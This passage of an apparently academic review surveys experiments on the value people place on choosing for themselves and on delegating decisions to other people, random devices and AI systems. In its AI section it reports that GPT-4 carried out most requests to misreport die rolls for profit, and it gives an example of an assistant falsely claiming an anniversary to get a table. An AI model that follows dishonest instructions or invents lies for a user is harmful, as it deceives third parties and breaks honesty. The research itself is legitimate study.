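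An error of 25 points in $X$ changes lottery B's average payoff by 12.5 points. If we ignore risk, even a delegate who was sure to pick the worse lottery would lower such a person's average payoff by only 12.5 points, far less than the average price. A calculation that accounts for risk aversion gives a similar answer. For participants who were at least moderately consistent, picking the better lottery was worth about 1% of the utility at stake. It was worth considerably more to the 4.3% who were highly inconsistent, so their prices probably reflect some ordinary self-interest.

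Badly matched lotteries can't explain the negative prices. Picking the better of two unequal lotteries never makes a person worse off, so a bad match can only raise what she would pay to choose. Careless answers in the second half are a likelier cause, and negative prices were rarer among the people whose earlier answers were most consistent. But more than a fifth of that group would still have paid to delegate.

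Another check was to see what people picked when they had kept the choice. Of 743 participants, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. On its own, this is weak evidence that people were indifferent between the two, because an even split could also come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, as Saravanan and colleagues pointed out about anonymous votes. The evidence is stronger because people were no more likely to take B when its top prize was larger, as they would have been if the researchers had tended to set that prize too high. The assumed utility curve also mattered little. When Freundt and colleagues tried two other curves, the average price changed by less than a point.

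Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, shouldn't make participants avoid delegating to a stranger here, because they value the two lotteries equally and so have no reason to care which one the stranger picks. Distrust shouldn't matter either, since a delegate's bad judgment can't hurt them when both options are equally good, and people who said they trusted others paid neither more nor less than people who didn't. Those who described themselves as more willing to take risks paid more to choose, although delegating is, if anything, riskier.

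Anticipated regret can also affect whether people choose for themselves. Someone who expects to blame herself for an unlucky pick has a reason to delegate, and someone who would resent a stranger's unlucky pick has a reason to choose. This kind of regret is a form of chooser dependence rather than an alternative explanation of people's choices, because it makes an outcome worth more or less to a person depending on who chose it. A learner would need to know about it as much as about a wish for autonomy.

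### Another person, a coin or a bot

Liking or disliking leaving things to chance could also produce these prices. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), 29% of participants were willing to pay for a random device to choose between lotteries for them, close to the 27.1% who would have paid to delegate here. Some people may delegate because a stranger's pick is similarly unpredictable. People who dislike leaving a choice between equally good options to chance would pay to choose. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show how much of the behaviour comes from such tastes.

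In the coin treatment, people who didn't choose for themselves delegated to a fair coin, which involves chance but no other person. If tastes about chance explained everything, people should pay about as much to avoid the coin as to avoid a stranger's choice. They paid half as much, which suggests that about half of the average price has to do with another person deciding. The other half could come from a wish to choose, a dislike of chance or both.

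The difference was much larger among the most consistent participants. Their average was 76 points when the delegate was a person and 15 when it was a coin, and the 15 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that result holds up, what seems to be a love of choosing is mostly reluctance to let a stranger choose. However, it rests on only 97 people in the coin treatment, whom the researchers recruited more than a year after the main sample. The comparison is also imperfect because participants knew the coin's odds but not the stranger's.

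Ferreira and colleagues used the older delegation game and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They designed treatments to separate three motives: self-reliance (the wish to carry out one's own decision), independence (the wish to be free of another person's decisions), and power over someone else. In one treatment the agent was a person, so all three motives could be at work. In another it was a computer program, which left only self-reliance. In a third, the program made decisions for a passive person who received the agent's earnings, so the principal could still exercise power but had no other person's decision to escape. They estimated each motive by comparing the treatments.

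Participants in both countries valued keeping the right to decide, but self-reliance was the only motive with a statistically significant effect. Replacing the human agent with a program did not eliminate the premium. Independence made no detectable difference, although it seems to matter a lot in the coin treatment.

A difference in timing between the two games may explain part of the disagreement. In the delegation game, the principal has already picked a project and an effort level when the computer determines whose plan goes ahead. She is defending a plan, which a program can displace as thoroughly as a person can. In the lottery experiment, participants set their price before picking anything. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar suggestion when they compare their result with Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, in which people stated a price before deciding and independence did matter.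 They think the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence. Nobody seems to have tested this in a single experiment.

The disagreement affects the choice between the two models that fitted all the data on the woman and her host but made different predictions about a new chooser. The results with the bot favor the model with the feature "she chose it herself", while those with the coin favor the model with "another person chose it". Anyone who wants to apply the results of either experiment to an AI delegate has to pick one of these models or run the experiment with an AI delegate.

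The delegation game showed no preference for power, perhaps because the principal's own money was at stake. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) adapted the two-step method to decisions about other people's earnings. Each participant first chose between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other a varying amount, until the researchers had found two divisions that she considered equally good. They then measured how much she would pay to choose between those divisions for a new pair of strangers, instead of letting somebody else choose.

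Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4% would pay to decide, 18.8% would pay not to, and 39.8% would pay nothing either way. The average price people would pay to decide was 2.5% of the points they had been given to spend. The fitted utility was thus right for 39.8% of people, which is about twice the share in the lottery experiment but still a minority. The people who would pay more to decide also tended to care less about equality in the first step. People who are keen to make decisions for others may therefore decide differently from the rest of the population.

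### Who wants to choose

A short questionnaire may not tell a developer which users want to make their own decisions. Freundt and colleagues compared the prices people would pay to choose for themselves with five established measures from psychology and survey research, including scales for how far people feel in control of their lives and how much they desire control. None had a statistically significant relation to the price. Even for the measure with the strongest relation, a person one standard deviation higher would pay only about 0.06 standard deviations more. However, most of these measures cover how much freedom people believe they have rather than how much they want. Someone who feels in control of her life may be happy to let another person pick her lottery, so the result is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it first seems.

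Men would pay more than women on average. Other personal characteristics, apart from willingness to take risks, explained little.

Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the intrinsic value of choosing in large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that many people value choosing for its own sake, but how much they value it differs greatly between countries. Within countries, people who put more weight on self-reliance and personal identity valued choosing more, so questions about values may be a better guide to this preference than questions about how much control a person has. Between countries, the differences were related to power distance, a measure of how people regard hierarchy, but not to measures of individualism. Nine countries are too few to establish either of these between-country results, and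 Freundt and Herz call the evidence suggestive. It still casts some doubt on the common assumption that caring about personal choice is a trait of individualistic cultures. In preference learning, a value of choosing measured in one country could be badly wrong for another, even if people in both ranked the same outcomes the same way.

### From lotteries to other decisions

Lotteries suit these experiments because a researcher can raise a prize by a few points until two lotteries match, which isn't possible with careers or medical treatments. Lottery choices are also unusually free of social and personal meaning, since nobody is watching, no convention makes one lottery the polite choice, and no lottery expresses who the chooser is. Freundt and colleagues warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on context and that their results don't generalise directly.

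The stakes were small as well. Ten points were worth less than a penny online, so the average participant would have paid less than 7 pence to choose. The stakes were higher for the students in the laboratory, where 1,000 points were worth 5 Swiss francs, and they would have paid about 22 centimes on average. That was more money than the online participants would have paid, but a slightly smaller share of the stakes. Together with the larger premium that Bartling and colleagues found in games with double stakes, this suggests that the value of choosing grows with the stakes and is not a fixed amount.

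What ordinary comparisons can show depends on how the value of choosing personally grows. If choosing personally adds an amount that depends on the decision as a whole, that amount cancels whenever both options have the same chooser, as before. If it instead adds 5% to the value of each option, the gap between them also grows by 5%. A gap of 1 point becomes 1.05, and the person picks the better option 74% of the time instead of 73%. This difference is visible in the data in principle, but a learner would probably model it as the person answering a little more carefully.

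The amount people pay to make one decision themselves may also not predict what they would pay to make many. Freundt and colleagues point out that autonomy could be like other goods, with each additional unit worth less to people who already have plenty. Their method would then measure the value of one more choice to people who already make many every day. Someone who would happily give up one choice between two lotteries might object strongly to losing a hundred decisions in a row.

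Some evidence comes from outside lottery experiments. In a survey reported in *Freedom counts* (2025), 4,902 people in ten countries compared sets of opportunities in a setting relevant to public policy, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. But they were judging what would be good for other people and didn't have to pay for their answers, so the survey is better evidence that people approve of choice than that they would give something up to have it.

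Matching the options also means that these experiments can hardly detect a reversal. The guest at the garden party values the comfortable chair at 10 and the plain one at 8 if the host seats her, but at 6 and 8 if she seats herself. A researcher following the two-step method would let her choose her own seat and make the plain chair worse until she was indifferent, at a value of 6 for each. If she then thinks the host equally likely to give her either chair, being seated is worth 8 to her on average, and she will pay up to 2 to leave the choice to him. The researcher would record a mild dislike of choosing, but would not learn that she minds only about taking the good chair, or that she would be delighted if the host led her to it.

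## Experiments in which the menu or another's intention changes what people want

To detect a reversal, an experimenter has to leave the two options unequal and change something else about the choice. Psychologists and economists have done this with pens and small sums of money. Some experiments changed whether anybody would choose afterwards, and others changed what the chooser, or someone dealing with her, could have done instead.

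### The rare pen

The last mango is awkward to take because someone else may want it. The closest experimental test of this uses ballpoint pens, though it began with a different question. Kim and Markus (1999), in *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity*, tested whether Americans like to be unusual and East Asians like to fit in. Travellers at San Francisco airport who filled in a questionnaire could pick one of five orange or green pens as a thank-you, with one or two pens in the rarer colour. Of the 27 European Americans, 74% took a pen in the rarer colour, compared with 24% of the 29 East Asians.

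Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, suspected that manners explained the gap between Japanese and American choices better than taste. They asked 55 Japanese and 50 American students to imagine choosing a pen from one rare and four common ones. When the description mentioned no other people, 53% of the Japanese and 70% of the Americans said they would take the rare pen. When the students imagined choosing first out of five people, the American share fell to about the Japanese level. When they imagined choosing last, with all five pens still there, 71% of the Japanese and 72% of the Americans wanted the rare one.

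Every student had answered the questions in the same order, which could have affected the results. So Yamagishi and colleagues put the question to 53 more Japanese students, each of whom saw only one version. The majority preference reversed: 38% of those who imagined choosing first picked the rare pen, compared with 62.5% of those who imagined choosing last. The study was small and hypothetical, with a p-value of 0.03. The percentages imply groups of 29 and 24, which means that 49% of all 53 students picked the rare pen. A learner given their answers without the order of choosing would therefore infer that these students hardly care about colour.

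The first version of the question, which doesn't mention other choosers, most resembles ordinary comparison data. The Japanese answered it much as they did when choosing first, and the Americans much as they did when choosing last. If Yamagishi and colleagues are right, the two groups wanted similar things but made different assumptions about whether others would choose after them. A developer who collected such answers in both countries would then record the different assumptions as a difference in taste.

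The size of that difference today is less clear. In *Selecting the special or choosing the common*, Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny (2022) asked 729 people the unspecified question online. Of those born in the United States, 62.5% chose the rare pen, compared with 50% of those born in China. The correlation between country and choice was 0.12, compared with 0.52 at the airport. They did not vary the order of choosing, so their study tests the cultural difference but not the reversal.

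The pens are an imperfect parallel to the mango, because a person who takes the rare pen first leaves four people without a chance at it, while a person who chooses last deprives nobody. Someone who cared which pens other people ended up with could therefore show the same pattern, as Frisch did with the cakes. A learner that scored everyone's end results would get this pattern right.

A second study, with real pens, helps here because it varied who was watching. Yamagishi and colleagues let 654 Japanese students take a pen from a cup, which either the experimenter held or stood on a desk in a private booth. Hasegawa, in *「文化」をめぐる行動随伴性(1)*, a Japanese critique of the pen studies, gives the breakdown. Among students who had just done a task alone, 35% took the rare pen in front of the experimenter and 57% did in private. Among students who had just played a game in which other players monitored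 them, the share was below 20% either way. Whoever is watching, the same pen leaves the cup, so concern about other people's pens can't easily explain the gap. It fits the guest who avoids the good chair for the sake of her reputation. (The students came from 12 different experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

Hasegawa also objects that a person who grabs a pen without looking gets the single rare one 20% of the time. At the airport, 31% of the East Asians who saw one rare pen took it, which is more than chance, even though Kim and Markus took this low figure as a preference for the common colour. A learner fitting scores to these choices would find the rare pen preferred to each common pen by nearly two to one if it treated the five pens as separate options, but would find the common kind preferred by more than two to one if it treated them as two kinds. Kim and Markus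 replied that random picking would have produced 20% with one rare pen and 40% with two, whereas they observed 31% and 15%. But the figures seem to come from groups of 16 and 13 people, and Hasegawa notes that some people could have picked at random while others did not.

One possible reason, he suggests, is that inspecting a plate of watermelon for the largest slice looks greedy in itself, so a polite person takes whichever is nearest. If he is right, the watched students were avoiding the act of choosing and had no particular wish for a common pen.

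### Giving money when taking it is possible

In a dictator game, one participant decides how to divide money with a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of dictators give something away, and economists long took this as evidence that people care about what others receive. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this by adding options to take money. Both students in a pair received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the basic version, the dictator could give the stranger any part of the extra $5. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the stranger, and in a third, up to $5.

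| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with money both had earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose a learner saw only the basic version, in which 17 dictators gave and 7 didn't, and assigned each final division of the money a fixed score. Those scores would predict the same ratio of givers to non-givers among the dictators in the second row who didn't take the dollar. For that to hold, about 23 of the 46 dictators in that row would have had to take it. List's figures imply that far fewer did. Most of the drop in the share of givers came from dictators who kept what they had.

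The drop in giving has held up well. Bardsley's *Dictator game giving* (2008) found it independently, and Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found a fall from 74% to 34% in a representative sample of Danish adults. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reran an earlier meta-analysis that had reported no significant effect of a taking option, and found a clear negative effect. In the most recent replication, Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026), the share of Czech students who gave fell from 64% to 42% (p = 0.057).

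Cox, List and colleagues (2024) argue in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that this behavior is consistent with Property $\alpha$, the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu stays chosen when other options disappear. If a dictator takes $1 when taking is allowed, she loses her first choice when it isn't, and Property $\alpha$ doesn't restrict what she picks instead. She could even give $2, though that would violate convexity, a standard assumption that implies she should choose the nearest option still available, which is giving nothing. List's data are hard to reconcile with convexity, but they don't show that anyone reverses their ranking of two divisions of the money from one game to another.

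Cox and colleagues ran an experiment with 306 dictators, who each divided $30. In one version the dictator started with $19 and could give or take up to $8, finishing with $11 to $27. In another she started with $23 and could give up to $8 but not take, finishing with $15 to $23. Every division in the second version was also available in the first. Only 5% of dictators chose the even split from the smaller menu. The odds of choosing it from the larger menu were 5.7 times as high, which puts the share at a little over a fifth.

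Fixed scores for the final divisions cannot produce this result, because under the logit formula adding options can only reduce an existing option's share. Perhaps one dictator in six showed a reversal. The starting amounts also changed with the menu, so the menu may not be the only cause.

A second comparison keeps the starting amounts fixed and uses the same people twice. Ninety-nine dictators kept $19.63 on average when they could give or take, and $20.53 when they could only take. Taking seems to have become easier once they could no longer give. Cox and colleagues left out dictators who gave in the first case and did nothing in the second, since the smaller menu may have forced that change. But they seem to have kept any who gave in the first case and took in the second, which weakens the result slightly because Property $\alpha$ doesn't constrain those people's choices either.

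Korenok and colleagues (2014) kept the menu of final divisions of $20 fixed and changed only who held the money at the start. According to Cox and colleagues, recipients finished with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with all the money, and with $6.31 when the recipient started with it and the dictator decided how much to take. In *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions, Flage (2024) also found that dictators are more generous when they decide how much to take than when they decide how much to give. In Cox and colleagues' own experiment, the corresponding difference was 12 cents and not statistically significant.

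Whether a learner should respect this effect is debatable. Taking a stranger's wages differs from declining to share one's own, and most people would stand by that distinction on reflection. But when an experimenter hands out $20 and it sits for five minutes in one account instead of another, the difference is closer to a change of wording. List's last row is more persuasive, since both students had spent half an hour sorting mail for their money. Two thirds of these dictators neither gave nor took, although they had the same options as the dictators who took $2.48 on average.

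In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), which Cox and colleagues also discuss, participants could play a dictator game or skip it, in which case they received $10 and the other person nothing. Many skipped it even when the game offered more than $10 to divide. With $11 to divide, they could have kept $10.50 and given away 50 cents, leaving both people better off. A learner that scored only payoffs would not predict that they would stay out. They seem to have wanted to avoid being asked to share, much as Norma wishes the decision had never been hers.

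### Offers from people and from machines

In these games, the dictator's own options or starting position changed. In bargaining experiments, a person can face the same two options every time while what someone else could have done varies. The standard setting is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

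In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two possible offers. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other differed in each of four games, and the responder knew what it was. Each of the 45 responders played all four games.

| What the proposer could have offered instead | Responders who rejected 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
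| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, nothing for the responder | 9% |

The responder always chooses between getting 2 points while the proposer gets 8, and both getting nothing. A learner that recorded only these payoffs would pool the answers and predict a rejection rate of 24% in every game. That prediction would be 20 percentage points too low when the proposer had passed up an equal split, and 15 percentage points too high when the proposer's only alternative was worse for the responder.

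Most responders accepted the offer in every game, so the majority's preference never reversed, but some individuals' preferences did. Twenty people rejected the offer in the first game and four in the last, so at least 16 of the 45 changed their answer. This is better evidence than the dictator games provide, because the same people changed their ranking of the same two end results, with money at stake. The end result matters as well, because 18% of responders gave up money to avoid an unequal division even when the proposer had no alternative.

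*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) varied the source of an offer to share $10. Participants stated the smallest amount they would accept. On average, this was $2.91 if the offer came from another participant who would keep the rest, $2.08 if it came from a neutral outsider, and $1.20 if it came from a random device. A typical participant would therefore reject $2 from a self-interested person but accept it from a random device. A learner trained on responses to people's offers would wrongly predict that participants would reject some machine-made offers.

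Removing the proposer's stake in the outcome lowered the average demand by 83 cents, and removing the human altogether lowered it by another 88. A human chooser therefore mattered even without a selfish motive. The coin treatment in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues also showed this, although the two experiments measure different things.

In *Testing Theories of Fairness* (2008), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that both rewards and punishments were much weaker when dice, rather than the first player, determined the first move. But Cox and colleagues compared two games in which a first player can send money, which triples on the way, and a second player can send some back. In one of the games, the first player could have taken money instead. Second players who had received the same amount repaid about the same in both games, although the estimate is imprecise and based on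 only 78 people.

Abraham and Krčál likewise found no effect of intention in a dictator game with a taking option. Dictators took an average of 8 units from recipients who had chosen to enter the game, making themselves vulnerable, and 6 from recipients entered by a random device (25 units were worth €1). Perhaps people resent a deliberate slight more readily than they reward someone for choosing to take a risk. That would fit these two results and the rejected offers, but not the rewards in the dice experiment.

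### Norms, preferences and the experimenter's wishes

Bardsley suspects that giving in dictator games is partly an artefact of the experimental design. A student who receives money from a researcher, with a form for passing some of it on, may infer that the researcher hopes they will. Adding an option to take money suggests a different purpose. If this were the whole explanation, the results would reflect how students interpret the form, and a learner would have little reason to model them.

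List's earned-money treatment is evidence against the explanation that participants follow hints about what the researcher wants. Dictators with the same taking options behaved quite differently once both sides had worked for the money, although the work may have been a hint too. The bargaining results are even harder to explain this way. A responder always has the same two choices, accept and reject, and it isn't obvious why the proposer's unused option would suggest that the researcher wanted her to reject.

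List himself favors an explanation based on social norms, in which giving nothing is shabby when it is the meanest option but respectable when the dictator could have taken money. Krupka and Weber (2013) had people rate how appropriate each action was, separately from the dictators' choices. Cox and colleagues report that when the money started divided between the two players, raters approved of larger final shares for the recipient, and dictators left recipients $3.11 on average instead of $2.46. Abraham and Krčál asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. When taking became possible, the average answer changed from receiving 25 units to losing 17.

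When recipients had chosen to enter, the option to take reduced giving only from 50% to 43%, and expectations also fell less. Abraham and Krčál think people are less sensitive to the menu in this case because a request for help is closer to ordinary life. But they acknowledge that the difference between the two drops in giving was not statistically significant.

A norm and a stable preference over comprehensive outcomes can produce the same choices, since a person may always prefer to do what is proper. If the preference is stable, a full description of the choice is enough for a learner. The pen scenarios are the best evidence for this, because Japanese and American students gave almost the same answers once they knew they were choosing last. If people are instead following a norm, the learner also needs information about which norm they will apply in new settings.

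Cox and colleagues try to supply a general rule. They define a moral reference point,

$$r=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)e,$$

where $e$ is what each player starts with, $P$ is the least each can expect when the other does as well as possible, and $\lambda$ is a person's weight on the second. When the reference point moves in someone's favor, that person should end up with more. Anyone who knows the menu and the starting amounts can compute $e$ and $P$ in advance, so the rule makes predictions for new games, which a bare appeal to norms does not. It correctly predicts the 90-cent difference between the games with and without an option to give, and the direction of the results from Korenok and colleagues. It did less well on the effect of starting amounts in their own experiment.

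There may also be no single rule that fits everyone. *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game* reports an experiment that kept the possible payoffs the same and changed only whether participants gave to the recipient or took from them. Women left recipients more when taking, men left them more when giving, and the two shifts cancelled out. A learner that fitted one score to everyone would have found no difference between giving and taking.

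## Experiments and surveys in which the delegate is an AI

People accepted a smaller share of $10 from a random device than from a person who stood to gain, and they paid half as much to stop a coin from choosing their lottery as to stop a stranger from choosing it. If an AI delegate is more like the device or the coin than like a person, people should hand decisions to it more readily than to each other. But in surveys, large majorities say they want humans to make risky decisions. Experiments with AI delegates have found preferences in both directions, and the direction seems to depend on whether the person answering would otherwise have to make the decision.

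### Handing a decision to a person or a machine

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both AI and human delegates, even when they knew that the delegates performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Differences between participants cannot explain this preference, because each participant could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human.

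This ranking puts the AI between the participant and the other person, which is awkward for both of the models that fitted the data on the woman and her host. The feature "she chose it herself" puts an AI with the other delegates, and the feature "another person chose it" puts it with her. To put the AI in the middle, a learner needs both features. (Participants may also have thought the AI was better at the job than the human, which would produce the same ranking without any chooser dependence.)

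Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice that many people would rather not face, between a $5 donation that buys a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that buys vitamin A for seven children. Both reduce the risk that a young child dies, and the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and the other half could delegate it to an AI. They knew nothing about how the delegate would decide, and anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

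In a study of 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In a second study of about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. Most people kept the decision in both cases, but they delegated more often to an AI.

The students also explained their choices in their own words. Hüholt and Szech report that 19% of those who delegated to the AI mentioned responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. Converting these percentages to numbers of people, with 400 students in each group, gives a different impression.

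| | AI as delegate | Person as delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 68 | 27 |
| Because the delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

About the same number of students wanted to be rid of the responsibility no matter who took it over. Most of the extra delegation to the AI came from students who said it would make the better decision, which sounds like ordinary instrumental delegation.

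Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second study, they asked everyone to rate how well an AI can make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.81 among people who could delegate a real donation to an AI, and 2.63 if the donation was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to a person, it was 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical. An AI's ability doesn't depend on whether the donation is real, so the higher rating may come from people who wanted to hand over the decision and needed a reason. The difference is small, though, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. People who delegated also felt less responsible than those who didn't, by 0.76 points on a similar scale, and by a further 0.24 points if the delegate was an AI.

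Norma would not hand her decision to someone certain to give her all the money, but she might be tempted to use this kind of delegate, because she could not predict what it would do and would never find out what it did.

### Real and hypothetical donations

The second study also shows how far answers about an imagined decision can mislead a learner. The table gives the share who delegated.

| Delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
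|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person. The gap between the two delegation rates was 14 percentage points with real donations and 5 with hypothetical ones.

On a Bradley-Terry scale where deciding personally scores zero, the AI scores −0.86 and the other person −1.66 in the real choices, so the AI is about halfway between the other two. In the hypothetical answers, the scores are −1.05 and −1.34. A learner trained on the hypothetical answers would rank all three choosers correctly but recover well under half of the difference between the delegates. These scores describe a population, and they combine beliefs about skill with feelings about responsibility.

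Part of the error may come from how Hüholt and Szech made the decision hypothetical. They told participants that anyone who kept the decision would never have to say which charity they preferred. Keeping it therefore required no hard thinking, whereas in the real version it did. A typical annotator is in much the same position, because after saying "I would rather decide this myself" on a form, they don't have to decide anything.

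### Advice that people can overrule

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a bargaining game to compare delegating to an AI with two other ways of using one. Three players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and earned a bonus for the value they gained. Each of the 243 participants played three games, with a different form of help in each. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move, and the player could not overrule it. The same language model provided all three forms of help, and players could play without it on any turn.

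Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a fraction of the most it could have gained. Groups of people without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment.

| Form of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

The most popular form of help did almost nothing for the group, while the Delegate raised its gains by about 16%. The Delegate result is less certain than it looks, because its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three forms of help.

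It is also unclear whether players lost money by preferring the Advisor. In games with a Delegate, players who never used it to make an offer gained slightly more than those who did (0.218 against 0.201). Those players may have been better bargainers, so the difference doesn't prove that delegating was a mistake. But it does make the group's gains a poor measure of what an individual gives up for control.

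Players' behavior was less lopsided than their stated preferences. They used the Advisor for 55% of their offers and the Delegate for 49%. When people are asked which form of help is best, each must name one, so a slight preference that many share can look strong.

Among players who asked the Advisor for an offer, 71% sent it unchanged. A Delegate would have done much the same thing in those turns. One player who liked the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." This player might value choosing for its own sake, but might also want protection against bad offers. Players didn't know that the AI was good at the game, so they had a reason to want a veto even if they rarely used it.

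In three experiments on finance and romance, Schaap and Bosse (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) had 841 participants compare algorithms and human decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits. Because the descriptions varied control and benefits as well as the chooser, the researchers could see how much each mattered. They found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Control and benefits both mattered, and people weighed them differently in the two settings. A choice between just "an algorithm" and "a person" can't separate these influences, because respondents have to guess how much control they will keep and how good the result will be.

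### What people ask a machine to do

Delegating can also change what a person wants done. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten rolls of a die and received 1 cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

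| How the participant reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Picked an example dataset to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the first.

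The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would be honest 14% of the time. But random picking would produce full cheating only 14% of the time too, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, puts the rate of full cheating at between a third and a half. Köbis and colleagues also got the same main results when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest participants.

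Vague instructions seem to reduce honesty more than the change of chooser does. Honesty falls by 20 percentage points between the first two rows, where the reporter changes from the participant to a machine but the lie stays explicit. It falls by another 60 points between the second row and the last, where the machine still reports, because the participant no longer has to say what the lie is.

A learner that saw only the reports people made personally would infer that they value honesty above a few cents. If it saw only the dial settings, it would infer that they prefer the money. To serve these people, a developer has to decide which of these preferences is really theirs.

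Perhaps people always wanted the money and only the discomfort of entering a false number held them back, much as the guest avoids the good chair because of the looks she would get. In that case, a machine that spares them the discomfort gives them what they wanted. But honesty may instead be a rule they apply to their own conduct, as Sen's constrained chooser removes options before ranking the rest. Their use of the dial doesn't show that they have given up this rule, because they never have to accept or refuse a lie when they set it.

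The second row of the table supports the rule. When people had to tell the machine exactly what to report, three quarters asked for honest reports, so most of those who turned the dial towards profit would presumably not have written down the lies their setting required. If a wish counts as a person's own only when she would stand by it after hearing what it involves, the dial settings mostly do not count. If a user tells her assistant to get the best restaurant table it can, and it falsely says that it is her anniversary, her instruction permitted the lie but is weak evidence that she wanted it.

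People write to language models in ordinary sentences, as they would to a person, so Köbis and colleagues could also vary the delegate while keeping the form of the instruction the same. They had 390 participants write instructions for a human and for a machine. The participants classified about a quarter of the instructions as asking for cheating, with no clear difference between the two delegates (p = 0.12).

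What happened next did depend on the delegate. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating, while people carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. The same request therefore amounts to more when it goes to a machine. Someone who gives a human a dubious instruction may be half expecting a refusal, and a learner that treats the instruction as a full statement of her wishes would miss this. (GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now well behind the leading ones, so their rates of compliance say little about current systems.)

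Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where members of a group give up money to avert a shared loss. This may be because instructing an agent makes people settle on a plan before they can be tempted to let others pay. Delegation had no such benefit in the die-roll task, because people don't need a plan to tell the truth.

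### Deciding and being decided about

Who bears the result may explain why participants prefer the machine in some experiments and the human in others. In Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's hiring experiment, participants would otherwise have done the hiring themselves, and they preferred the machine. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), workers chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would make the hiring decision between them and a rival. In the baseline version, they picked the manager more often.

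Hüholt and Szech describe a similar split in an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) on a fictional round of layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were relatively willing to leave the decision to an AI, while the people affected by the decision preferred a human. Interviews suggested that the deciders mainly wanted to avoid the responsibility. An employee who might lose her job doesn't have that responsibility, and she may want someone who can be moved by her circumstances.

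Members of the public mostly answer like the employee. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) surveyed representative samples in six countries, asking whether a human or an algorithm should decide in ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. The respondents did not have to make the decisions themselves, so choosing the algorithm would not have relieved them of that burden.

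But observers sometimes prefer an AI, even where morals are involved. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that consumers rated an AI more favorably than a human when its job was to uphold moral rules that somebody else had set. For example, a clothing company might use an AI to check whether its suppliers obey a ban on forced labour. The researchers contrast this role with making moral decisions, where earlier research found that people resist AI. They think people suspect a human official, but not a machine, of ulterior motives. The bargaining result with a random device is consistent with this explanation.

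| Who answered | What the delegate would do | Preferred delegate |
|---|---|---|
| People who would otherwise decide (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf) | Hire or forecast | AI |
| People who would otherwise decide (Hüholt and Szech) | Choose which children to help | AI |
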